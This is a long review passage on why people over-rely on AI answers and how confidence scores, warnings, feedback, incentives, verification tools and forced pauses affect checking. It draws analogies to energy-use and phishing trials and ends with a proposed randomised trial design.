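Redesigning an AI disclaimer in this way might make users look at it more often, but it would not show them which answers to doubt. Vance and colleagues recommend removing routine alerts and saving the changing designs for important messages. The flag in the earlier example would fit that advice because it marked only 30 of 100 answers as doubtful. Of those 30 answers, 14 would be wrong, compared with 20 of the 100 that would carry a standing disclaimer.

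### Alerts and approval prompts at work

Doctors face a similar problem, known as alert fatigue, when decision-support software interrupts them too often. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, treat it as a form of underreliance, in which doctors grow annoyed with or sceptical of the recommendations and ignore even the correct ones. The cause could be habituation, learning or both. If nine in ten alerts about a drug are irrelevant to the patient, a doctor who dismisses them all has correctly learned that most are irrelevant, but will miss the relevant ones.

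Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of first using a decision aid from the change that comes with repeated use:

effect after long use = effect on first use + change from repeated exposure

To separate the tool's initial effect from the effect of repeated exposure, a hospital could give the tool to some doctors at the start and to others later, while a third group works without it. Suppose that doctors who have just received it make 10 more correct decisions per 100 than the third group, and that those who have had it since the start make 4 more. Repeated exposure has then reduced the benefit by 6 correct decisions per 100. Readers of a trial that reported only the 4 would wrongly conclude that the tool had never been much use.

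Wang and Baiocchi call the last term in the equation the "habituation effect", but it includes growing overreliance and learning as well as lost attention. They suggest interviewing doctors to find out which of these is responsible. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with the possibility that repeated use changes people's behaviour.

Programmers who work with AI agents also see frequent prompts, asking them to approve an action before the agent takes it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than newer ones but also interrupted the agent more often. This looks more like learning than habituation, because people who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more. But people who become experienced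 users may have worked differently from the start, and the data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

A high approval rate is also hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. A company that mistook approval for trust might remove a safeguard that its users still wanted but were too busy to use properly.

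### Learning to read a confidence score

People can learn what an AI's confidence scores mean if they find out which answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers showed 200 people a series of animations of moving coloured dots. After each one, participants saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common, along with its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately found out whether it was. Every colour had the same number of dots, so people could do well only by learning what the scores meant.

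The AI was right half the time in every group, but the meaning of its scores varied. With the overconfident AI, for example, the best policy was to reject any answer with a score below about 75%. The table shows how often people judged the AI correctly:

| AI's confidence scores | First 10 rounds | Last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
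| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI mistook 62% of its wrong answers for right ones in the first rounds and 19% in the last. By then, they also recognised 92% of its right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious. This result is better than in the city photograph experiment, where telling people that their AI was overconfident also made them reject more of its right advice.

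Li and Steyvers model the learning with one central equation:

ln(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here, c is the confidence displayed on the screen and v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The equation converts both to odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and takes the logarithm. The result is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The number b is the person's baseline trust, which raises or lowers all their estimates. The number w is their sensitivity to the displayed confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the displayed confidence at face value, someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w trusts the AI less when it is higher.

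After each round, the model adjusts b and w in proportion to the person's surprise, which is the gap between v and what happened. If someone gave an answer a 90% chance of being right, both numbers change a lot when it was wrong and barely change when it was right.

On average, people started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. Putting these averages into the equation shows roughly what people had learned. The last column follows from how the researchers generated the scores.

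| Confidence on the screen | Person's estimate at the start | Estimate after 50 rounds | AI answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | Almost none |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 26% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | Almost all |

People had learned that a score of 50% was a bad sign and that a score of 90% was very reliable, but they still trusted the AI too much at scores in between.

The reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people never became reliably better than chance, getting no more than 60% of their judgments right in the last 20 rounds. Fewer than 15% failed to learn in the other groups. The successful learners ended with an average w of −2.15, which means that they treated higher confidence as a sign that an answer was more likely to be wrong. The others ended at 0.01, which means that they had stopped using the score. They no longer believed that higher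 confidence was a good sign, but they hadn't discovered that it was a bad one. This could look like habituation, but the score was the only information they had for judging the answers.

Chatbot users would probably learn more slowly. The scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Language models' confidence scores are usually much less informative, so users would learn less from each outcome. The experiment also took only about nine minutes, and nobody tested whether people remembered what they had learned the next day.

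### After a run of confident errors

Misleading confidence scores can affect how people judge an AI even after the scores become informative again. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge 60 answers from a simulated AI, each shown with a confidence score. Participants bet up to 10 cents on each judgment and then saw whether the AI had been right. For one group, the AI was wrong on questions 11 to 15 but showed at least 70% confidence. Its scores were informative before and after those questions.

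After seeing the five confident errors, people bet an average of 5 cents and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time. A group that had not seen such errors bet 7 cents on average and judged it correctly 89% of the time. Seeing right answers with very low confidence lowered bets less, but people who had seen them still earned only 4.2 cents per question afterwards, compared with 5.2 for those who had seen only informative scores and 4.0 for those who had seen the confident errors.

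The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. One error had no significant effect on later bets, but three did. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five were judging the AI almost as well as those who had seen none (90% and 92% correct), but they still bet less (5.3 cents, compared with 6.8). They seem to have relearned how to use the scores without regaining their confidence. People were betting on their own judgment, including when they judged that the AI was wrong, so a low bet doesn't necessarily mean that they relied on it less, although Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI.

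Confident errors on one type of question also lowered bets on another. When the errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions of that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. If a company launches a badly calibrated confidence score, users may therefore keep doubting it after it improves, and in subjects where it was always reliable. This is a reason to test a score before release, although a session of under seven minutes can't show how long these doubts would last in real use.

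### Learning without feedback

People who use chatbots in everyday life seldom get the immediate feedback that participants had in these experiments. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that people mostly ask about things they don't already know, so they have trouble spotting errors. The consequences of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. When a job application fails, the applicant can't tell whether the chatbot's advice was to blame. Some questions about history or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

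Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters in four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, students answered the question again and then learned the right answer.

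In the fifth conversation, the model argued against the student's first answer. It persuaded 95% of the students it had advised correctly in all four earlier conversations, 80% of those it had advised correctly in half of them, and 61% of those it had misled in all four. Students had learned something from its record. One reason most of those it had always misled still followed it is that the researchers had chosen a question each student felt unsure about.

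People who were not told the right answers did not learn which models to trust. Overall, those who were told came to follow a helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time, compared with 38% and 48% for those who were not. People also relied heavily on the models from the start, not just after seeing them perform well, and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of errors.

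None of these experiments tested a confidence signal, but the instructions in at least the first two included a general warning that "the advisor may not always be correct". In the second, which gave no feedback, the helpful and unhelpful models were still about equally persuasive, so the warning did not enable people to tell a good advisor from a bad one. It may have made them more cautious in general, but there was no group without the warning to compare them with.

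People can habituate to a confidence score just by seeing it repeatedly, but to learn how reliable it is, they also need to find out whether the answers were right. Chatbot users see many answers and get little of this feedback, so they may stop noticing the score before they learn whether to trust it. Feedback is better in some uses, such as programming, where users usually find out quickly if code doesn't run, although code that runs perfectly can still have a security hole. A product could also provide some feedback by showing users how often its past answers at each confidence level were right, for example that 7 of the last 10 answers marked "90% sure" were right.

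### Two weeks of real use

Gig drivers, who take jobs through apps such as Uber and DoorDash, do get prompt feedback, because they know their earnings by the end of the day. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers in four American cities a tool that recommended when to work and predicted their earnings. The drivers were to use it on seven days within two weeks. Some saw a single figure for each hour and for the week, while others saw a range from a pessimistic to an optimistic estimate. A third version added more cautious wording to the range, and a fourth gave daily totals instead of a weekly one.

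At first, drivers who saw plain ranges trusted the tool more than those who saw single figures, with average ratings of 4.18 and 3.34 out of 5. After the seven days, the ratings were 3.52 and 3.59, a difference that could easily be chance. Drivers who saw ranges with cautious wording began at 3.37, so the wording seems to have cancelled the initial advantage of ranges. But they were more likely than drivers who saw single figures to keep using the tool from one day to the next.

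The advantage of ranges may have disappeared because drivers learned more from their earnings than from the display. Drivers trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it predicted. In interviews, three drivers said their first day or two with the tool had affected how willing they were to follow it for the rest of the study. Another lost trust because the pessimistic estimates seemed too low to believe. Habituation could also have contributed, but the study could not detect it.

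Dropout may also explain part of the change, because only 33 of the 51 drivers finished and the four versions lost different numbers of people. Each version started with only about 13 drivers. The study measured trust and willingness to continue, and an earnings forecast is not right or wrong in the way a chatbot's answer is, so the study does not show whether any of the displays reduced overreliance.

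Even so, it is one of the few studies to compare ways of showing uncertainty over repeated real use. Chen and colleagues note that some earlier research tracked trust in AI for weeks or months, but that studies of systems in real use did not compare designs. No published trial appears to have followed chatbot users for several weeks to see whether a confidence score, warning or source link still reduces how many wrong answers they accept.

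Research on long-term AI use without such indicators suggests that people may also become less confident in their ability to check answers. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves. On difficult problems, the share who felt confident that they could check a solution rose from 86% to 91% and then fell to 68%. On simple problems, it fell from 100% to 86%. These are self-assessments, and the lower ones may well be more accurate. But someone who notices and believes a warning may still accept the answer if they doubt that they could find the mistake.

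## From doubt to checking: effort, incentives and forced pauses

People who doubt an AI's answer often accept it anyway. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, some participants hesitated over an error, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted the error. Accepting a doubtful answer can be careless, but it can also be sensible, because checking takes time and many mistakes do little harm.

### When checking is worth the effort

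*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation of how reliance on AI develops in a group, gives each simulated user three choices: solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer but verify it at a cost. The choice between accepting and checking depends on four quantities:

- p = the chance that the answer is wrong
- L = the loss from acting on a wrong answer
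- c = the chance that a check catches the error
- k = the cost of the check, which is mostly time

Someone who accepts the answer loses p × L on average. Someone who checks it pays k and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, for an average total of k + p × (1 − c) × L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

p × c × L > k

Suppose a user values her time at $20 an hour and the AI is wrong 10% of the time. She asks who directed a film, to settle a friendly argument. She would pay 50 cents to avoid the embarrassment of a mistake, and a one-minute search, which takes 33 cents of her time, would catch 90% of errors. The search would save her 0.10 × 0.90 × $0.50 = 4.5 cents on average, which is less than it costs, so she should accept the answer. Then she asks about the dose of a medicine for her child. She would pay $10,000 to avoid the harm from a wrong dose, and a ten-minute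 call to a pharmacist, which takes $3.33 of her time, would catch 80% of errors. The call would save her 0.10 × 0.80 × $10,000 = $800 on average, so she should make it.

The same rule shows when a confidence signal should change what people do. In the earlier example of a flag for doubtful answers, 47% of the flagged answers and 9% of the others were wrong. The table applies those rates to the two questions above and to a question about a bus time, where a mistake would waste time worth $2:

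| Question | Check if the chance of error is above | Best choice without a flag | Best choice with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film director | 74% | Accept | Accept |
| Bus time | 19% | Accept | Check |
| Child's medicine | 0.04% | Check | Check |

The bus time is the only case where the flag should change whether someone checks. A mistake about a film's director is too minor to justify a search even when the answer is doubtful, and a medicine dose is important enough to call about even when the AI seems sure. So when an experiment with trivia questions and small payments finds that a signal doesn't increase checking, the participants may still have understood the signal.

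But people act on their own estimates of these quantities. Fluent prose can make p seem smaller than it is. The time a check takes is certain and immediate, while the loss may come months later or fall on someone else, such as a client. A patient who thinks she couldn't follow a medical source may put c near zero. Because the rule multiplies p, c and L, a warning that doubles her estimate of p will then make almost no difference.

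### Feedback in the shower

Saving energy also takes effort for a small and distant reward, and several experiments show what helps people act on information about it. *Overcoming Salience Bias* (Tiefenbeck, Goette and colleagues, 2018) tested feedback on a single activity while people could still change it. The researchers gave 697 Swiss households of one or two people a small meter that fits between the shower hose and the shower head. For the first ten showers, every meter displayed only the water temperature. After that, the meters in two randomly chosen groups also showed water and energy use, a rating from A to G, and a polar bear on an ice floe that shrank as the shower went on. One of these groups also saw how much water the previous shower had used. The control group still saw only the temperature.

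Feedback cut energy use by 22%, or about 0.6 kilowatt-hours per shower. The full effect appeared in the first shower with feedback and did not weaken over the two months of the trial. Showing the previous shower's water use made no further difference. People saved energy mostly by taking shorter showers.

The participants had all been in an earlier trial of smart electricity meters, which gave feedback on the whole home and saved 0.2 kilowatt-hours per household a day, compared with 1.2 for the shower meters. Tiefenbeck and colleagues did not randomly assign households to one kind of feedback or the other, and the people who signed up for the shower trial may have been more motivated than the rest. Heating water also uses a lot of energy, so there was more to save. Still, it is hard to explain a sixfold difference by these factors alone.

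Well-timed feedback also has to show the right information. *Beyond the Margin* reports a trial with 775 Finnish households in which a shower timer had no detectable effect. A water-saving shower head reduced the household's daily water use by about 5%, and the same shower head with real-time feedback reduced it by about 10%.

Knowledge alone may not be enough either. In *Complementarities in Behavioral Interventions*, Fang, Goette and colleagues (2023) gave shower meters to 351 students in German dormitories, who paid a flat fee for utilities and so saved no money by using less. Some got real-time feedback on their water use, some got emailed reports on the water, energy and carbon dioxide from their showers, some got both, and some got neither. Real-time feedback alone cut energy use by 17–18%, or 0.4 kilowatt-hours per shower, throughout the three-month trial. Reports alone had no detectable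 effect, although surveys suggested that students learned from them. But adding reports to real-time feedback saved another 0.23 kilowatt-hours per shower.

Fang and colleagues explain this with a model in which people take only part of the true cost of a shower into account. In its simplest form:

share of the cost taken into account = knowledge × attention

If both are 50%, people take 25% of the cost into account. Correcting one raises the share to 50%, a gain of 25 points, while correcting both raises it to 100%, a gain three times as large. Another German shower trial did not find this pattern. According to CAIS, a German internet research institute, real-time feedback reduced water use per shower by about 29%, reports comparing households by 9%, and the two together by 35%, slightly less than the sum. The trials therefore don't settle whether reports need real-time feedback to work,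 but real-time feedback had the larger effect in both.

A confidence score beside an answer resembles the shower display because both concern one decision and appear when the user makes it. But someone in the shower only has to turn off the tap, while a chatbot user who sees "40% sure" still has to find the right answer.

### Price rises with and without a display

Jessoe and Rapson (2013), in *Knowledge is (Less) Power*, tested whether people respond more to a financial incentive when they can see the effect of their actions. In the summer of 2011, they raised the price of electricity for 230 households in Connecticut during six periods of two to four hours. All 230 got alerts before each price rise, and a random 100 also had an in-home display. A control group of 207 other households had neither price rises nor displays.

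Depending on the type of price rise and the method of analysis, households without a display cut their use by 0% to 7% during these periods, and those with one cut it by 8% to 22%. The table shows the main estimates:

| Price rise per kilowatt-hour | Notice | Cut without a display | Cut with a display |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | One day | 7% | 17% |
| $1.25 | 30 minutes | None | 8% |

Among households that confirmed receiving the alert, those with a display cut their use more, so the displays did more than make people aware of the price. Jessoe and Rapson think the displays had taught people which appliances use the most electricity. Households had the displays for two to four months before the first price rise, and those that looked at them most often in the first month later responded most. But those households may also have been keener to save.

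The trial has other weaknesses. All the households were volunteers, and 28 of the 100 due to get displays dropped out, often because they never arranged an installation. The estimates in the table count all 100, so dropouts don't inflate them. When the researchers analysed the two kinds of price rise separately, the 8% cut was not statistically significant, and neither was the gap between the groups by the usual standard. No group had a display without price rises, so we can't tell what effect the display would have had alone.

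If AI users respond similarly, raising the penalty for a mistake will have more effect when people also know which answers to check and how. A larger price rise had less effect when people had only half an hour to prepare. Likewise, an employee who sees a warning just before a deadline may have a strong reason to check but no time to do it.

### Paying people to be right

Three of the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether money makes people more careful with an AI that is usually wrong. Participants with something at stake gained 10 cents for each right answer about a film, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table covers the participants who had AI advice:

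| Advice and reminders | Declined, no stakes | Declined, with stakes | Right, no stakes | Right, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, stakes explained once | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| On request, reminder at every question | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Automatic, reminder at every question | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Stakes also made participants ask for advice less often when they could choose whether to see it. The average number of requests over the six questions fell from 5.4 to 4.9 in one experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the other. In the two experiments with reminders, stakes had no effect on the accuracy of people without AI, so the gain among those with AI probably came from resisting bad advice rather than from trying harder at the questions.

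The remaining overreliance cost people money. Under these rules, declining a question carried no penalty, so answering was worthwhile only with a better than even chance of being right. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, people with AI and money at stake got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, for an average loss of 6 cents a question. People without AI declined 41% and lost about half a cent a question.

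Larger stakes might do more. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which holding people accountable for accuracy made them less likely to follow an automated aid when the evidence contradicted it. But these experiments cannot show how incentives affect useful reliance, because the AI gave almost no right answers. The researchers also did not record whether participants looked anything up, so the results show that people relied less on the AI, but not whether they checked more.

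### When the means of checking are at hand

Another way to encourage checking is to make it easier. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a web search for the question. The chatbot was right on half of them. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards.

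Most people checked either everything or nothing. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People were less likely to check if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. A search button doesn't show which answers need checking, so people seem to have followed their own habits and guesses. Because everyone had the button, the experiment can't show how much the button reduced overreliance.

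People who visited more websites did not get more answers right either. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which sources conflict or are easy to misread. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the chatbot sometimes named the Anopheles mosquito, a group of species, instead of the Champawat tigress. People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but they had chosen to do so, so the consultation itself may not explain their accuracy. A second AI could also repeat the first one's mistakes.

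Checking can even do harm. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news stories. The checking rule leaves out this risk. If m is the chance that a check leads someone to abandon a right answer, then

net gain in right answers per check = p × c − (1 − p) × m

Suppose people who check an AI's answers correct half of its errors but also abandon 5% of its right answers. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking 100 answers corrects 5 errors and loses 4.5 right answers. If it is wrong 5% of the time, checking corrects 2.5 errors and loses 4.75 right answers, so people would do better not to check. As AI improves, careless checking becomes more likely to do harm than good.

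Products can also build the check into the answer. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy for cancer. Each person saw a small warning icon, a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, or neither. Some of those with the button had to press it to continue, while for others it was optional.

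*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that trust fell only among people who pressed the verification button; the warning icon alone did not lower it. When the check was optional, nearly half of the participants used it. This is one of the few direct comparisons between an indicator and a checking tool, and it favours the tool. But people who chose to press the button may have been more sceptical already, and the experiment measured how credible people found the information, not what they did with it. Because all the information was false, the experiment also can't show whether pressing the button would have preserved trust in a right answer.

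### Forced pauses

Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can follow a recommendation, for example by having them commit to their own answer or wait before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

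*To Trust or to Think* (2021), the best-known test with AI, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. An explanation gives reasons for an answer rather than an estimate of its reliability, so this result does not show that forcing works better than a confidence score or a warning. Bo and colleagues compared a disclaimer with making people work out the AI's answer for themselves, but the results were too close to show which was better.

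Many experiments on indicators use a two-stage design, in which participants answer before they see the AI's advice. This already forces them to pause, so any benefit from the indicator comes on top of the benefit from answering first. Chatbot users rarely have to commit to an answer first. The same indicator could therefore have a larger effect in ordinary use, because there are more errors left to prevent, or a smaller one, because users have no answer of their own to fall back on.

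Later results with forcing are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three forcing designs reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, and they worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *To Trust or to Think* had likewise found that forcing most benefited people who do enjoy it. A forced pause gives people time to think but doesn't ensure that they use it, and the extra time may not help people who lack the knowledge to judge a case.

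The checking rule suggests a different approach, which is to make answers easier to verify. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. In another experiment it describes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they got no explanation, and fewer still when they saw the complete solution. Withholding part of a solution makes people do more of the work, but it can also remove what they need to find the mistake.

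### What a pause costs

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that the forcing designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome. *To Trust or to Think* found a similar conflict between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. Customers who dislike a forced delay can switch to a chatbot without one, an option that participants in an experiment don't have.

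Forcing can also reduce useful reliance. When Bo and colleagues left the last step of the bean calculation to participants, people followed less of both the good and the bad advice. This drawback grows as AI improves, because more of the answers that people have to work for are right.

The time spent on pauses depends on how often they appear. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a 30-second pause leads people to catch a quarter of the errors they pause over. Pausing before every answer takes 50 minutes and catches 5 errors, or one every 10 minutes. Pausing only at the 30 answers that the earlier flag marks as doubtful takes 15 minutes and catches 3 or 4 of the 14 errors among them, or one about every 4 minutes. If the AI were wrong on only 5 of 100 answers, pausing before every answer would take 40 minutes for each error caught, and using the flag would reduce that to about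 13 minutes.

A targeted pause therefore makes better use of people's time, and they may tire of it more slowly because they see it less often. But its benefit depends on the quality of the confidence signal. In the first example, the 6 errors that the flag misses would appear without a pause, and a user who is used to pausing only over flagged answers might accept them more readily than before. For a question like the one about the child's medicine, where even a tiny chance of error justifies a check, the product should ask for one whatever the confidence score.

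## How far the energy findings carry over, and a trial that would test them

Some energy findings depend on home energy reports describing what the household did, so they may not apply to the indicators in today's AI products. A confidence score describes the AI's answer, not the user's behavior. A user who had caught the last ten errors would see the same score as one who had accepted them all.

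### Whose behaviour the feedback describes

In Kluger and DeNisi's theory, feedback works by drawing attention to a gap between people's behaviour and a standard they care about. As Karlin and colleagues summarise it, that standard can be a target, people's own past performance or what others do.

A label such as "40% sure" under an answer doesn't show users a gap between their behaviour and a standard, because it doesn't describe their behaviour. It can help them decide whether to rely on that answer, but it doesn't tell them how often they have relied on wrong ones. Warnings, source links and provenance labels don't describe users' behaviour either.

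The theory therefore gives no reason to expect people to respond to a confidence score the way households respond to a comparison. Heavy energy users save the most partly because the comparison shows them the largest gap, but the people who accept the most wrong answers see the same score as everyone else. Findings about attention are more likely to carry over. Households reacted less to each new energy report after the first few, and people also looked less at security warnings they had seen before, even though the warnings, unlike the reports, did not describe the reader's own behaviour.

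Overreliance also resembles energy use in ways that make feedback harder to give. Karlin and colleagues point out that energy use is an invisible by-product of other activities, consists of many separate acts and matters little to most people. Likewise, nobody sets out to accept a false answer, and the error usually goes unseen. Overreliance also consists of separate acts, so someone may be careful with a chatbot's arithmetic but careless with its dates. The stakes vary more than they do with energy use, since a mistake about a film does no harm but an invented citation can damage a lawyer's career.

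### A report on the user's own errors

A company could give AI users feedback in the theory's sense. Suppose experts had checked some of the answers a user received last month. The company could tell her that she accepted 4 of the 10 wrong answers and 57 of the 60 right ones, while careful users accepted 1 of the wrong answers and 57 of the right ones. This would describe her behaviour and give her a standard to compare it with. Because the feedback includes both rates, she couldn't match the careful users by rejecting everything.

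The user could still respond in unhelpful ways. She might decide that everyone misses a few errors, dispute that the answers were wrong, or switch to a chatbot that sends no reports. The report's wording could also matter. Kluger and DeNisi's review, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), suggests that feedback becomes less effective as it moves people's attention from the task to themselves. To keep her attention on the task, the report could tell her that she missed three wrong dates in contract summaries, rather than that she is less careful than most people.

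Her record would also be much less precise than a meter reading. If she accepted 4 of 10 wrong answers, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. The company would have to check many more answers before it could fairly praise or warn her.

The closest large trial comes from computer security. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation for eight months. About once a month, the employer sent each employee a fake scam email. Most of those who clicked its link learned that they had failed a test and saw advice on spotting such emails, while a randomly chosen control group saw only an error page.

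The training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, which means many people can hardly have read the advice. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1% or 2% of employees fell for some emails, while about 30% fell for others. Without a control group, a run of emails that were easy to spot would have made the training look successful.

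Research on phishing training has followed the same course as research on energy feedback. Lab studies and small trials mostly found clear benefits, while large randomised trials found little or none. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier 15-month trial of 14,000 employees in which trained employees failed more often than untrained ones.

Feedback on AI errors might work better. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback helped people learn which models to trust, but they got it after every conversation. In phishing tests, only the people who click get feedback, typically about 10% of recipients. A monthly record of the AI errors a user accepted would cover more cases than a phishing test but arrive much later than the feedback in the experiments.

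### Selective use is harder to measure than less use

An indicator fails if it lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, and an equal rise can also be misleading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting advice from an AI that drew on several types of data. People correctly chose whether to follow the AI in 61.8% of cases when they saw only its overall advice, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice based on each type of data.

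However, people were following the AI more often, not getting better at telling right advice from wrong. The added reliance helped because they had been rejecting so much right advice. Over the whole experiment, they overruled right advice in 20.8% of cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. With a less accurate AI, the same increase in reliance could have lowered their accuracy. A company that tracked only the share of good decisions would not have noticed that people were no better at judging the advice.

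AI systems also improve, so people may be right to become less cautious. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and users accept 40% of its wrong answers, so they accept 8 errors in every 100 answers. Two years later, it is wrong 5% of the time and users accept 80% of its wrong answers, so they accept 4 errors in every 100 answers. The rate of overreliance has doubled, but users accept half as many errors. Whether they should check more depends on how much the remaining errors matter. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measurement becomes more important as AI improves, because the outputs become more convincing and the errors harder to detect.

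Utilities already read meters for billing, so they can measure the outcome of an energy trial at little extra cost, whereas an AI trial needs someone to establish which answers were right. Utilities can also keep measuring households that throw their reports away, but a chatbot company can't follow users who dislike a warning and move to a competitor. If the most irritated users leave, results from those who remain may make the warning look better than it is.

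### Which lessons to keep

The most useful lessons from the energy trials are about how to run a test. A company should choose at random, from all its users, who sees an indicator, and expect a smaller effect than in studies with volunteers. It should then remove the indicator for some of those users, also chosen at random, to see how much of the effect lasts, as utilities did with energy reports.

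The energy figures don't carry over. We can't use a saving of 1% or 2% to predict how many wrong answers a confidence score will prevent, and the decay of 10% to 20% a year was observed in households that had received reports for two years and could buy efficient equipment. Comparing people with the average user would also be a poor approach, since the average user checks so little.

The effect of the first few home energy reports faded within months, while the effect of two years of reports lasted much longer. A good hypothesis for AI is that people who have seen an indicator for longer will keep more of its benefit after it is removed.

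### Five groups over 16 weeks

A trial could test this with customer service staff who use an AI to draft replies. The company's manuals contain the right answers, so experts can establish which drafts are wrong. The trial would assign staff at random to five groups:

- no confidence score at any time
- a real confidence score throughout
- a real score that disappears after week 12
- a placebo score throughout
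- no score until week 16, then a real one

To test the effect of longer exposure, the company could remove the score from half of the third group after week 4 instead.

The placebo would look like the real score but contain no information about which drafts are wrong. The company could shuffle the real scores among the drafts, which would keep the same mix of high and low figures but make most of them false. Or it could show the AI's overall accuracy on every draft, such as "95% sure". That figure is true on average and deceives no one, but staff might tire of a constant figure sooner than a changing one, which would make the comparison less exact.

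In addition to the three effects in the equation given earlier, Wang and Baiocchi define a skilling effect, which is what remains when people lose access to an algorithm after long use. The invented results below show how all four work, using the share of wrong drafts that staff accept:

| Group | Week 1 | Week 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 40% | 40% |
| Real score throughout | 30% | 34% |
| Real score removed after week 12 | 30% | 38% |
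| Placebo throughout | 36% | 40% |
| Real score first shown in week 16 | 40% | 31% |

In week 16, the four effects would be:

- global effect = real score throughout − no score = 34 − 40 = −6 points
- immediate effect = score first shown in week 16 − no score = 31 − 40 = −9 points
- habituation effect = real score throughout − score first shown in week 16 = 34 − 31 = +3 points
- skilling effect = score removed − no score = 38 − 40 = −2 points

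The score's benefit has shrunk from 10 points in week 1 to 6 in week 16. Staff who see the score for the first time in week 16 benefit by 9 points, so one of the four lost points must have a cause other than repetition. For example, the staff may have gained experience, or the customers' questions may have changed. Someone who simply compared week 1 with week 16 would attribute all four points to repetition.

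Wang and Baiocchi named the skilling effect out of concern that people who use an algorithm for a long time may lose their own skills. In this trial, it measures whether the effect of the scores lasts after they are removed, much as the energy studies tracked households whose reports had stopped. The skilling effect could also be negative, because staff who are used to seeing a low score on doubtful drafts might assume a draft without one is safe and accept more errors than if they had never seen scores.

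The placebo helps explain why the benefit shrank, which the four effects alone can't do. In week 1 of the example, the placebo prevents 4 points of overreliance, presumably by reminding people to check. The real score prevents 10, so its information accounts for the other 6. By week 16, the placebo prevents none and the real score prevents 6, so people have become used to the reminder but are still using the information. If the gap between the real score and the placebo had closed instead, the company would need to find out whether staff had stopped reading the score or had learned that it was a poor guide.

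The trial should randomise people rather than drafts. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 52 assigned help separately for each decision, so the same person made some decisions with it and some without. They show that this design biases results when earlier exposure changes later behaviour, as it would if staff grew used to the score. If colleagues are likely to discuss the scores, the trial should randomise whole teams, which would require more people.

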